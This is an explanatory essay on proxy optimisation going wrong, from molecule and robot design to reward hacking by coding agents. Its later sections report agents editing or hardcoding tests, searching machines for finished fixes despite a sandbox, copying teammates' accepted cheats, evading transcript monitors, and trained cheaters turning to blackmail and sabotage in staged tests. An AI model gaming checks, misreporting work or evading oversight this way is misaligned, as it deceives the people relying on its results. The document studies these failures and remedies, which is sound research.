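Suppose a coating of thickness *x* has strength 6*x* − *x*². Engineers have measured thicknesses of 0, 1 and 2, and found strengths of 0, 5 and 8. The best straight line through these points, 0.33 + 4*x*, is within 0.7 of every measurement. If their machine can apply any thickness up to 6, a search for the highest predicted strength picks 6, where the line predicts 24.3 and the true strength is zero.

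The optimiser's curse is the tendency of a search to select options whose value has been overestimated. It is worse here because the search can reach designs very different from those in the model's training data, where the model's errors are larger. Proteins and robots have hundreds or thousands of adjustable parts, and most combinations don't work, so almost any large change produces a useless design.

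*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which a standard evolutionary search, guided by a fitted model, designed fluorescent proteins. The best protein in the data scored 0.789. The search proposed 128 new ones, and the best of them averaged 0.054 over eight trials.

### Molecules that score well but have no recipe

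In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) examined software that designs drug molecules to get high scores from a model. They took public data on molecules tested against three proteins and split each dataset in half. They trained one classifier on the first half and used it to guide the search. They trained a second on the same half with a different random seed, and a third on the other half. Each was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and a molecule's score was the share of trees that classed it as active. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) described and repeated this experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*.

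The guiding score rose throughout the search, while the two control scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search had exploited quirks of one model and one half of the data. They suggested stopping the search when the control scores stop rising.

Langevin and colleagues dispute the cause of the gap. They set aside a tenth of the molecules before training and found that the classifiers already disagreed about these. For the molecules the guiding model scored highest, its scores and those of the model trained on the other half differed by about 0.3 on average. A search that stayed among ordinary molecules could therefore have produced much the same gap. The datasets were small (one had 842 molecules, of which 40 were active), so each model had few examples to learn from. When Langevin and colleagues chose data and settings for which the classifiers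 agreed, and started the search from molecules like those in the data, the gap almost disappeared.

If the gap is mostly noise in the models, chemists need better data, but if the search is moving to strange molecules, they need to confine it. The second experiment changed both the models and the starting molecules, so it can't show which explanation is right. Even when all three classifiers agreed, its search produced molecules with long sulphur chains and repeated nitrogen-rich rings, which are very unlike drugs. Neither control score detects this problem. Reward models in ensembles shared errors in the same way.

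A useful molecule also needs a recipe, meaning a series of known reactions that starts from chemicals people can buy. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (Gao and Coley, 2020) used a planning program called ASKCOS to search for recipes. The program found one for 68.3 percent of a sample from ChEMBL, a database of biologically active molecules. It found recipes about as often for molecules from generators that only imitated a database as for molecules in that database. But when generators optimised molecules for difficult combinations of properties, ASKCOS found recipes for only 30.2 percent of the top hundred. Starting from a database in which 89.8 percent of molecules had recipes raised the figure only to 32.7 percent.

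For several objectives, discarding the molecules without recipes would leave few or none of the top hundred. Gao and Coley instead multiplied the objective by SA_Score, a quick estimate of how easy each molecule is to make. The share of molecules with recipes rose to 80.2 percent. The best molecule scored lower on the original objective, by more than 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1 for some tasks, but the best molecule with a recipe sometimes scored higher than before.

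Quick estimates are also proxies, and some are poor. Another estimate, SCScore, raised the share only to 55.4 percent. It was worse at predicting whether ASKCOS would find a recipe than counting the characters in the molecule's written formula. *Modular Framework for 3D Molecular Generation in Computational Chemistry Applications* describes generated molecules with flaws that neither estimate penalises, such as exposed boron atoms that water would attack.

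Another approach is to search only among molecules that come with a recipe for making them. *A generative model for molecule generation based on chemical reaction trees* (2021) reported that a planning program could find no recipe for about half of the molecules from one ordinary generator. Of the four generators tested, the one that built each molecule through a full series of reactions had the highest success rate. Gao and Coley cite laboratory evidence for this approach from a project that searched 99 million virtual molecules, all assembled using well-understood reactions. Chemists tried to make 51 of the top-ranked ones and succeeded with 86 percent.

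### Creatures that exploit errors in the physics

A simulator is a predictive model written from known physical laws instead of fitted to data. Its errors are often bugs or shortcuts, and they can occur anywhere. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which simulated evolution found such errors. Simulated evolution repeatedly makes randomly altered copies of the highest-scoring designs and scores the copies.

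In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator advanced in short time steps and treated velocity as constant within each step, an approximation called the Euler method. This worked well for ordinary movement, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy and unrealistic speed.

The added energy comes from the Euler method, which multiplies the energy of a limb swinging on a spring by 1 + (ωΔt)² at each step, where ω is the rate of swing and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, a full swing adds about 6 percent to the energy, which friction could easily hide. If ωΔt is 0.5, a full swing multiplies the energy by about 16. The simulator was reliable as long as nothing moved too fast, but the score did not penalise fast movement.

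Another simulator saved computation by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Soft robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the longer steps let their undersides sink into the ground. The simulator pushed them back out, and the force of these corrections made them vibrate across the floor. In a third case, Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a ship. It produced forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero, so the controller received a perfect score for braking gently.

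Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions, and not all of the stories are about failures. The collection therefore illustrates how such failures happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do. Some researchers fixed their simulators and continued their work. After Sims corrected the errors in his, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

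### Models trained to be pessimistic

Trabucco and colleagues apply the same idea of finding errors and repairing them to fitted models, but automate it. During training, they repeatedly run 50 steps of gradient ascent from measured designs to find new designs that the current model probably overrates. They then adjust the model to lower its predictions for those designs, using this training loss:

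loss = ½ × (mean squared error on measured designs) + α × (average prediction for found designs − average prediction for measured designs)

After training, they run the real search from the best measured design, again for 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions. The model remains overoptimistic if α is too small, but if α is too large, no new design looks better than the old ones. They therefore limit how far the average prediction for found designs may exceed the average for measured ones, and let α adjust to enforce that limit. One limit worked for all their tasks with continuous designs, and another worked for all those with discrete designs.

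They prove that, with a large enough α and some assumptions about the network, the average prediction for the designs found is no higher than their average true value. The prediction for an individual design can still be too high.

They compared methods on seven tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs and was judged by the true score of the best one. The table shows the earlier methods' results on three of the tasks.

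| Method | Fluorescent protein | Robot body | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best measured design | 0.789 | 0.565 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent on one ordinary model | 0.864 | 0.293 | 1.035 |
| Gradient ascent on the lowest prediction of several models | 0.864 | 0.479 | 1.391 |
| Search confined near known designs | 0.865 | 0.876 | 0.141 |

The pessimistic model beat the best measured design on all seven tasks, while each earlier method did worse than that design on at least one. On the robot controller, the pessimistic model scored more than 1.3 times as high as the best earlier method. Its average normalised score across all tasks was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next-best method.

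Ordinary gradient ascent did about as well as the pessimistic method on the protein and DNA tasks. Taking the best of 128 designs is also a lenient test, because a method whose designs were good only 1 percent of the time would still have a 72 percent chance of including at least one good design. The "true" fluorescence came from a neural network fitted to laboratory data, so this evidence has the same weakness as the experiments with gold reward models.

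### Searching near known designs

The confined search in the table comes from Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*. They leave the scoring model alone and add a second model, trained on known designs, that estimates how likely a design is to resemble them. The search then draws designs with probability proportional to

p₀(x) × P(success | x)

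where p₀(x) is the probability of design *x* under the second model, and P(success | x) is the predicted chance that its score exceeds a target.

Suppose an ordinary protein has a p₀ of one in a thousand and a 30 percent predicted chance of success, while a bizarre one has a p₀ of one in a billion and a 99 percent predicted chance. The search is about 300,000 times more likely to choose the ordinary protein. The formula gives the same distribution as the best policy under a KL penalty with λ = 1, if the reward is the logarithm of the predicted chance of success. That reward can't rise above zero, so an extremely high prediction gains almost nothing over a confident one.

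Random draws from p₀ would almost never meet an ambitious target. Brookes and colleagues therefore start with an easy target, refit the search distribution to the designs likely to meet it, raise the target and repeat. In each round they reweight the samples by p₀ so that the search doesn't drift away from known designs.

They tested this with a simulation based on real measurements of protein fluorescence. They trained the scoring models on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth of the data and allowed each sampling method 10,000 designs. The methods that ignored p₀ moved to proteins with high predicted but low true fluorescence. The confined search reached the highest true fluorescence, though the true values again came from a statistical model.

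This method needs a good model of what known designs look like. For the robot controller in the table, which has 5,126 adjustable numbers, the confined search scored 0.141, far below the best measured design. Trabucco and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of modelling the full range of valid designs.

For proteins, capping the number of mutations is a simpler way to stay close. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) allowed at most five mutations from the natural protein, so that its scoring model would remain a good proxy. A protein of 238 amino acids, the length of green fluorescent protein, still has about 10¹⁶ variants with exactly five mutations. But the right cap depends on the unknown true function. In the coating example, the straight line leads to a strength of 9 if engineers allow thicknesses up to 3, but a strength of only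 5 if they allow thicknesses up to 5.

### Planning with separate constraints

Pessimism and confinement both guard against unknown errors. When designers know a constraint, they can write it separately from the score and reject any candidate that breaks it. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) tests this for robot motion.

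TierCEM adapts the cross-entropy method, which samples many possible plans, keeps the best few, samples new plans similar to those, and repeats. TierCEM first checks the plans against a list of constraints in order of priority. Each constraint has a margin, which is positive if the plan satisfies it. If none of the plans that satisfy the higher-priority constraints also satisfies the next one, TierCEM keeps those that come closest.

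In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving its workspace. The table gives the results over five runs. Margins are distances, and a negative margin means the robot broke the constraint.

| What the planner used | Closest distance to goal | Obstacle margin | Workspace margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.21 | −0.85 | +0.64 |
| Exact margins | 0.23 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
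| Learned margins | 0.23 | +0.68 | +0.80 |
| Margins learned from half the workspace | 3.31 | +0.61 | +0.71 |
| Exact margins with random noise | 3.94 | +1.00 | +1.25 |
| Exact margins, wrong speed in the motion model | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

Without constraints, the planner drove the robot through the obstacle. Exact margins prevented this with almost no loss of performance, and margins predicted by a small neural network worked just as well. When the margins were inaccurate, the robot stopped well short of the goal because the planner treated safe areas as dangerous. Noise may have this effect because a plan's margin is the lowest margin at any of its steps. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35, the lowest of eight independent errors averages about −0.5, which is enough to make many safe plans look unsafe.

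Errors in the margins happened to be on the safe side here, but a network trained without data from part of the workspace could just as easily predict open floor where there is an obstacle, much as the straight line predicted a strong coating at a thickness of 6.

The wrong motion model was more dangerous because the planner checked exact margins for positions that the robot would not occupy. It predicted a safe path, but the robot broke constraints in three of the five runs. A hard constraint enforced inside a predictive model can therefore still be broken in reality if the prediction is wrong.

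Roldan Sanchez and colleagues found a similar limit in a task where a robot pushes a block and the planner predicts the future from images. When the obstacle and workspace boundary did not conflict, TierCEM reduced the time spent outside the workspace from 41.0 to 20.9 percent and the time in the obstacle from 12.0 to 9.6 percent. But the block ended up 26.7 pixels from its target instead of 14.8.

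### Whether separate constraints only move the problem

Designers still have to write the constraints, and if they could forget one when they wrote the score, they can forget it when they write the list. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration. In another case, an optimised lens system met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as earlier designs, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick.

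The order of priorities needs specifying too. In one navigation task, the robot could reach its goal only by leaving its lane or crossing an obstacle. When progress ranked last, TierCEM satisfied both constraints by keeping the robot still. With progress first, the robot reached the goal in all 40 runs and broke only the lower-priority of the two constraints.

The objection is right about missing constraints, but designers also have to decide how much each known constraint should count, which is easier when the constraints are separate. In the navigation task, a weighted score did as well as TierCEM once the researchers set one weight 25 times higher than the other. But the best weights for one block-pushing task were not the best for another. A ranking needs no such tuning, and no gain in the score can compensate for a collision that the planner could have avoided. Engineers can also test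 a separate constraint by itself. For example, they can check an obstacle detector against a tape measure and reuse it for every task in the room, but they would have to recheck a combined score whenever the task changed.

### Repeated rounds of physical testing

A physical test applies every constraint, including those nobody listed. In the coating example, the engineers would build the coating of thickness 6 and measure a strength of zero. The straight line would no longer fit, so they would add a squared term. The curve fitted to the four measurements would be exactly 6x − x², and the next search would pick a thickness of 3, with a strength of 9. One failed test is enough here because the true curve is simple.

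Protein engineers used directed evolution long before they had predictive models. They make random variants of a protein, measure them, and repeat the process with the best ones. A model can reduce the number of variants they need to make, but testing remains expensive. Gao and Coley describe a drug project that generated 30,000 molecules, filtered them to 40, and selected six of those based on how easy they were to make.

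Researchers therefore often use a computed score instead of a laboratory test. *Oracle-Budgeted Protein Design with Stochastic Search and Iterative Imitation* (2026) compares methods that alternate between proposing proteins and learning from their scores. Over ten rounds, the paper's own method found the highest-scoring protein on all eight benchmarks, though its advantage was statistically clear on only two. The scores came from benchmark models, and every method had the same number of rounds, so the result doesn't show how much repeated physical testing would add. *Generative Models as Adaptive Trust Regions for Discrete Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) acknowledges that a high predicted score in such benchmarks does not establish that a protein would be viable in an experiment.

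A second predictor offers a cheaper check. *RosettaSearch* (2026) uses one program to predict protein structures during the search and another, with a different design and training data, to judge the final proteins. This can expose errors specific to the first program, but not errors both programs share.

Some recent projects did test their designs in the laboratory. *AMix-1* (2025) reports testing 40 computer-designed variants of AmeR, a protein that binds to DNA, each with at most ten mutations. The best were up to 50 times as active as the natural protein. This is strong evidence that the method can find good designs, but the best results give little information about the typical design or how closely predicted and measured activity agreed. *g-DPO* (2025) examines that agreement more directly. It first scores new proteins with independent predictors, then reports measurements of the heat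 stability of variants of one protein and the expression of variants of an antibody, to check whether the predicted gains appeared in the laboratory.

Laboratory measurements are proxies too. The AmeR test inferred DNA binding from the glow of a fluorescent marker in cells, so a variant could score well by changing the glow in some other way. Checking the best variants with a different kind of measurement would expose that error, whereas improving the predictive model would not.

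## Coding agents that pass the test without doing the task

Testing a new protein in a laboratory is slow and expensive, but a computer can run a program and check its output in seconds. Developers who train language models to write code can therefore reward them for how the code performs when run, without a second model to predict it. They use a test suite, a set of small checks that each compare what the program does with what it should do. The true objective is software that does what the user asked for, and the proxy is passing the tests.

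*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers turn public software projects into training tasks. They take a bug that programmers have already fixed and restore the project to its state just before the fix. The agent receives this old version and a description of the bug. It earns its reward by passing hidden tests that fail on the old version and pass on the fixed one. Nobody has to judge the agent's work, so the training is easy to scale up.

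Rewards that a program computes by fixed rules can still be hacked, because they depend only on the final result. An honest solution and a trick that passes the same tests earn the same reward. These rewards avoid the errors of a learned reward model, and Wang and colleagues note that people often assume the fixed rules also make them resistant to hacking.

A test suite covers only a few of the inputs that a program will receive. It is still a good guide if the author wants the code to work in general, since code that handles the tested inputs properly will usually handle the others. That intention is an unstated constraint linking the proxy, passing the tests, to the true objective, working code. Suppose a function should decide whether a number is prime, and the tests use 2, 7, 9 and 15. A program that just stores those four answers passes every test but can't recognise any other prime.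 An agent can also alter or delete the tests, end the program before the checks run, or find a copy of the finished fix. The agent in the electricity-grid example also altered its check when it rewrote its simulator.

### Why hard tasks reward cheating most

A cheat can be rare at first and still spread through training. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts:

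advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a task, earning 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If 15 honest attempts fail and one attempt passes by storing the answers, the cheat has an advantage of 3.9 and each honest attempt has −0.26. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero, so the task neither encourages nor discourages cheating. Training therefore reinforces cheating most on tasks that the model can rarely solve honestly, the extreme case being a faulty test that no correct program can pass.

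Developers also look for tasks with mixed results, because a model learns little from tasks that it always passes or always fails. Gui was using the variation in reward between attempts to find such tasks, and noticed the cheating while reading what the models had done. Large variation can mean that a task is at the edge of a model's ability, but it can also mean that the only passing attempts are cheats.

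### Tests that contradict the instructions

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent leading models were hacking its tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites METR's finding that models such as OpenAI's o3 used increasingly sophisticated methods, including replacing the function that reports the time, which corrupted the scoring. Ordinary benchmarks count such hacks as successes. Researchers can detect them by reading transcripts, which is expensive, or by asking another language model, which is unreliable.

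Zhong and colleagues measured cheating by giving agents tests that no honest solution could pass. They took 103 short programming problems and 349 bugs in real software projects, and had a language model change the tests to contradict the task. One version changed a single test to require a wrong answer, and the other made the tests require two different results from the same code. They told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. Any agent that passed had broken its instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheated.

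On the software projects with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated in 54 percent of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50 percent and o3 in 49 percent. GPT-5's rate was 76 percent when only one expected answer was wrong, perhaps because it is easier to fake one answer than to satisfy two incompatible tests. On the short problems with one wrong expected answer, GPT-5's rate was 2.9 percent. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised the tests or gave different answers on successive calls.

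These rates measure what models do when they can't succeed honestly, so they are a poor guide to how often models cheat in ordinary work. A pass also doesn't prove that the model knew it was breaking a rule, because it might have taken a single odd test as an update to what the user wants. That explanation is much less plausible when tests conflict, since no sensible specification would require two different answers to the same question.

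Zhong and colleagues measured several ways to reduce the cheating.

| Change | Effect on cheating | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls almost to zero | Honest performance on the original tasks falls too |
| Make the tests read-only | Agents can no longer edit the tests | Agents can still write code that recognises them |
| Stricter wording, short problems | GPT-5 from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% | No significant loss of honest performance |
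| Stricter wording, software projects | GPT-5 from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% | Most of the cheating remains |
| Let the agent stop and call for a person | GPT-5 from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

The option to stop reduced cheating by the OpenAI models so sharply that much of it may have come from having no way to give up. In the main experiments, an agent that failed the tests received a message about the failure and had to continue. Allowing several submissions raised the average honest pass rate across all models from 80 to 83 percent on the original projects, and the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent on the impossible ones.

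Zhong and colleagues also asked Claude models to detect cheating in transcripts. These monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of cases on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the software projects. One monitor missed a case in which the agent made its code prefer an outdated setting, as the faulty test required, and justified this as backward compatibility. Training a model against a monitor can teach the model to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

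### Cheating when an honest solution exists

Gui tested models including Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on 20 hard but solvable tasks from three large projects, among them the Linux kernel. Gui had removed the finished fixes from the project history, blocked the network and made the environment read-only. Nearly every model still searched for a finished fix on some tasks, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. The searches started in the project's history, and some went on to its internal storage and then to the rest of the machine. Gui's precautions kept the models from finding anything.

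Such attempts were rare on easy tasks and more common on hard ones. Zhong and colleagues had found the opposite on impossible tasks, with more cheating on those that were easier in their original form. Both patterns make sense, because an agent that understands the code well can cheat more easily on an impossible task but has no need to cheat on a task with a real solution.

Some of the behaviour Gui counts may be innocent. Gui classes a search outside the project, including a look at the installed packages, as the most serious kind of attempt. But one task was to repair a package's dependencies and another was to add missing header files, and a programmer might well check what was installed before doing either. Gui argues that models learned to search from training tasks that accidentally contained the answer. The arithmetic of GRPO makes this plausible, but Gui observed only finished models,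 not their training.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids such arguments over classification by planting known shortcuts in 89 realistic coding tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one.

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the opportunity. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent hacked in any run based on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while an automated check flagged most runs on another benchmark. On the five tasks where at least one agent hacked, GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 instances per run, Kimi K3 averaged 0.8, and two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1. These averages seem to rest on only about ten runs per model. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 nearly always hacked by looking up the test questions that had been answered incorrectly and writing training examples to cover them. The GPT models mostly repeated one method with different random seeds and kept the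 best score.

There is less evidence from everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, while 1,566 were about agents doing more than the user asked. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many sessions were uneventful, so they can't show how often these problems occur. They suggest that users complain about overreach far more often than about faked tests, though a successful fake is harder to notice.

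### Copying a teammate's accepted cheat

Developers increasingly run agents in teams that build on each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent worked on a programming problem with one faulty test and was told not to cheat. Agents in a team could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

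Part of this gap could come from the problems themselves, because if one agent finds a cheat on a problem, the next agent might have found it anyway. Vaid therefore also set the record's contents directly. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna is probably due to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given this sentence and an empty record, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence.

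A teammate's cheat could spread because it is labelled as accepted and so looks permitted, or because it shows other agents how to pass. Both seem to matter. Copying of the same code fell from 96 percent to a still high 68 percent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 still cheated. A team's software should probably remove rejected cheats from the record instead of just labelling them.

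Warnings from honest agents helped most before the cheat had any approval. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when they could see an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 percent when they could see an accepted one. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, the share of cheaters grew over three rounds from 11 to 30 percent without warnings, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted them.

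Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents therefore don't inevitably copy the cheats they see, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and one kind of problem. Vaid also cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

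A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic suggests that when models learn to game coding tests, the damage can extend well beyond programming. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes and replicates the study.

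The remedy that most reliably prevented this was to tell the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. A model that cheats against its instructions may learn to ignore what people want more generally. If the instructions permit the cheating, the model is still doing what it was told, so training is less likely to change its character.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, on 103 problems with faulty tests and gave it hints about how to pass them. They then measured misbehaviour in conversations with an automated auditor and in two staged scenarios, where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat without permission averaged between 0.25 and 0.36 on the combined misbehaviour scale, depending on the training run. Models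 that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, but this did not predict how learning to cheat would affect it. Once it had learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55, worse than with no permission at all. They suggest that the documents had to override an existing association between cheating and misalignment, which is harder than creating a new one.

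Giving a model permission to cheat during training can also stop it from cheating afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in four settings and found that models learned less of the unwanted behaviour without losing much of the skill the training was meant to teach. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole nearly 100 percent of the time when the training prompt described it, and almost never once the researchers removed that description. The prompt described the exact loophole, so the method might not work as well for cheats developers haven't discovered.

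Some of the evidence is unfavourable. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code under a prompt that told it to be malicious. Earlier work had found that such a prompt reduced misbehaviour in standard tests, but in this study the misbehaviour returned under some other system prompts, including a benign one. Giving a model permission to misbehave during training may sometimes tie the bad behaviour to a context without removing it.

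Giving a model permission to cheat doesn't fix the reward either. A model that cheats throughout training isn't learning to solve the problems, and Jose and Stastny note that prompts permitting it to cheat can make it start sooner. When they closed the loopholes instead, the models didn't learn to cheat, and they misbehaved less. Closing loopholes is the better remedy when developers know about them, and permission is more useful as insurance against loopholes they have missed.

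### Approving steps instead of outcomes

Some cheats take several steps, with an early action that makes a later one easier to score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for these cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives an action credit only for its own reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it looks:

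ordinary training: reward for this step + expected later rewards

MONA: reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

Suppose an agent writes its own tests and then the code, and is rewarded for each step. Easy tests and thorough tests are both valid, so either kind gets a reward of 1. The code is rewarded for the share of tests it passes, which is all of the easy ones but only 60 percent of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 2 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA leaves the code's reward out when it trains the test-writing step, so both kinds of test get 1, and even slight approval for thoroughness makes the thorough tests score higher.

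Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The reward for the first step, writing tests, depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on how much they covered. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivial tests and earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less reward and wrote better code, although the overseer gave both agents the same information. In a gridworld, a fully short-sighted agent pushed one box into a hole as intended, while agents that planned further ahead blocked a camera so they could score twice.

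The overseer must judge each step by how good it looks beforehand, not by its results. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the outcome after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the agent learned to exploit the copy and the hacking returned. The restriction also prevents the agent from learning an excellent strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for existing systems.

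MONA also does not prevent cheats that take one step. An agent that writes the expected answers into its code gets its reward immediately, so MONA does not stop most of the cheating in ImpossibleBench. It is more relevant to agents that help to build their own tests or that work for long periods between checks.

### Automated researchers

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for remedies to ten problems, including reward hacking (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The agents proposed training methods for small open models, tried them, and kept improving the methods' scores on several safety benchmarks. Each score was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method closed.

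Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises neglect of any one benchmark. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 percent of three gaps has an ordinary average of 63 percent but a geometric mean of 43 percent, while a method that closes 50 percent of each gap scores 50 percent on both measures. This reduces the incentive to sacrifice one measured quality for another, but it can't protect a quality that no benchmark covers.

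For all ten problems, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. With the remedy for reward hacking, the model's score on school-level mathematics problems fell by 10 points. The model still passed the check for lost abilities because the check was too imprecise to rule out chance as the cause of the drop.

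Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the humans had up to eight hours for an idea and no chance to revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and is therefore subject to the optimiser's curse.

The automated researchers were also optimising a proxy, and sometimes they cheated. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method so that noise might raise its score. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Only resubmission raised any scores, and none of those scores became a reported result. Hidden benchmarks and code review seem to have worked well here, but the agents made little effort to avoid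 detection.

These results provide little evidence about coding agents. The reward-hacking benchmarks tested behaviours such as tampering with a grading rubric, and the hidden benchmark used text adventures in which reward conflicted with ethics. The target model had about 2 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the same remedy would stop a leading model from faking a software test.

### A chess engine and "your own ability"

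In all of these experiments, somebody had to decide what counts as cheating, which is not always obvious. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment designed by Dean Valentine. The prompt told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that this was an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" against a leading chess program, and that only a win would score. The model also had access to a copy of Stockfish, a powerful chess engine. It used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answers.

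Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a definition with an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines or other tools. GPT-6 Astra read it, never used the engine and lost all five games. Hoang also tried 41 shorter wordings and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. When asked about its "own reasoning", the model used the engine in one of the ten games. It used the engine in three games when the definition read "Your own knowledge", and in none with the other three wordings.

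Five games are enough to show that the definition made a difference. If it had no effect, the chance that the five games without the engine would be exactly the five with the definition is 1 in 53,130. But a model that still used the engine in 45 percent of games would have about a one in twenty chance of avoiding it in all five, so the sample is too small to show that the problem is solved. It also covers only one model and one type of game.

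Hoang concludes that the original result is weaker evidence than it seemed that the models knowingly broke the rules. Developers train these models to use tools, so a model could reasonably count the tools available to it as part of its ability. Commenting on the post, Brendan Long argues that this doesn't help users much, because Hoang could try every phrasing and see which worked, but someone who relies on an AI system has to know beforehand that it will do what they meant.

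Both are right, because reward hacking and disobedience are different. The evaluators wanted to know how well the model plays, and 19 wins by Stockfish did not measure that. The games were therefore reward hacking in the usual sense, regardless of what the model had understood. The choice of remedy depends on whether the model also ignored a limit it understood, because a clearer prompt fixes a misunderstanding but does much less for a model that disregards a clear rule. ImpossibleBench is better evidence of disregard, since GPT-5 still cheated in 54 percent of the software tasks under the strictest wording.

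Taken at face value, the results show that GPT-6 Astra cheated in all 20 chess games and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of Vaid's 84 cases. Both models came out in autumn 2026, but the tasks are too different to rank the models by these results.

### Narrower tasks and simpler metrics

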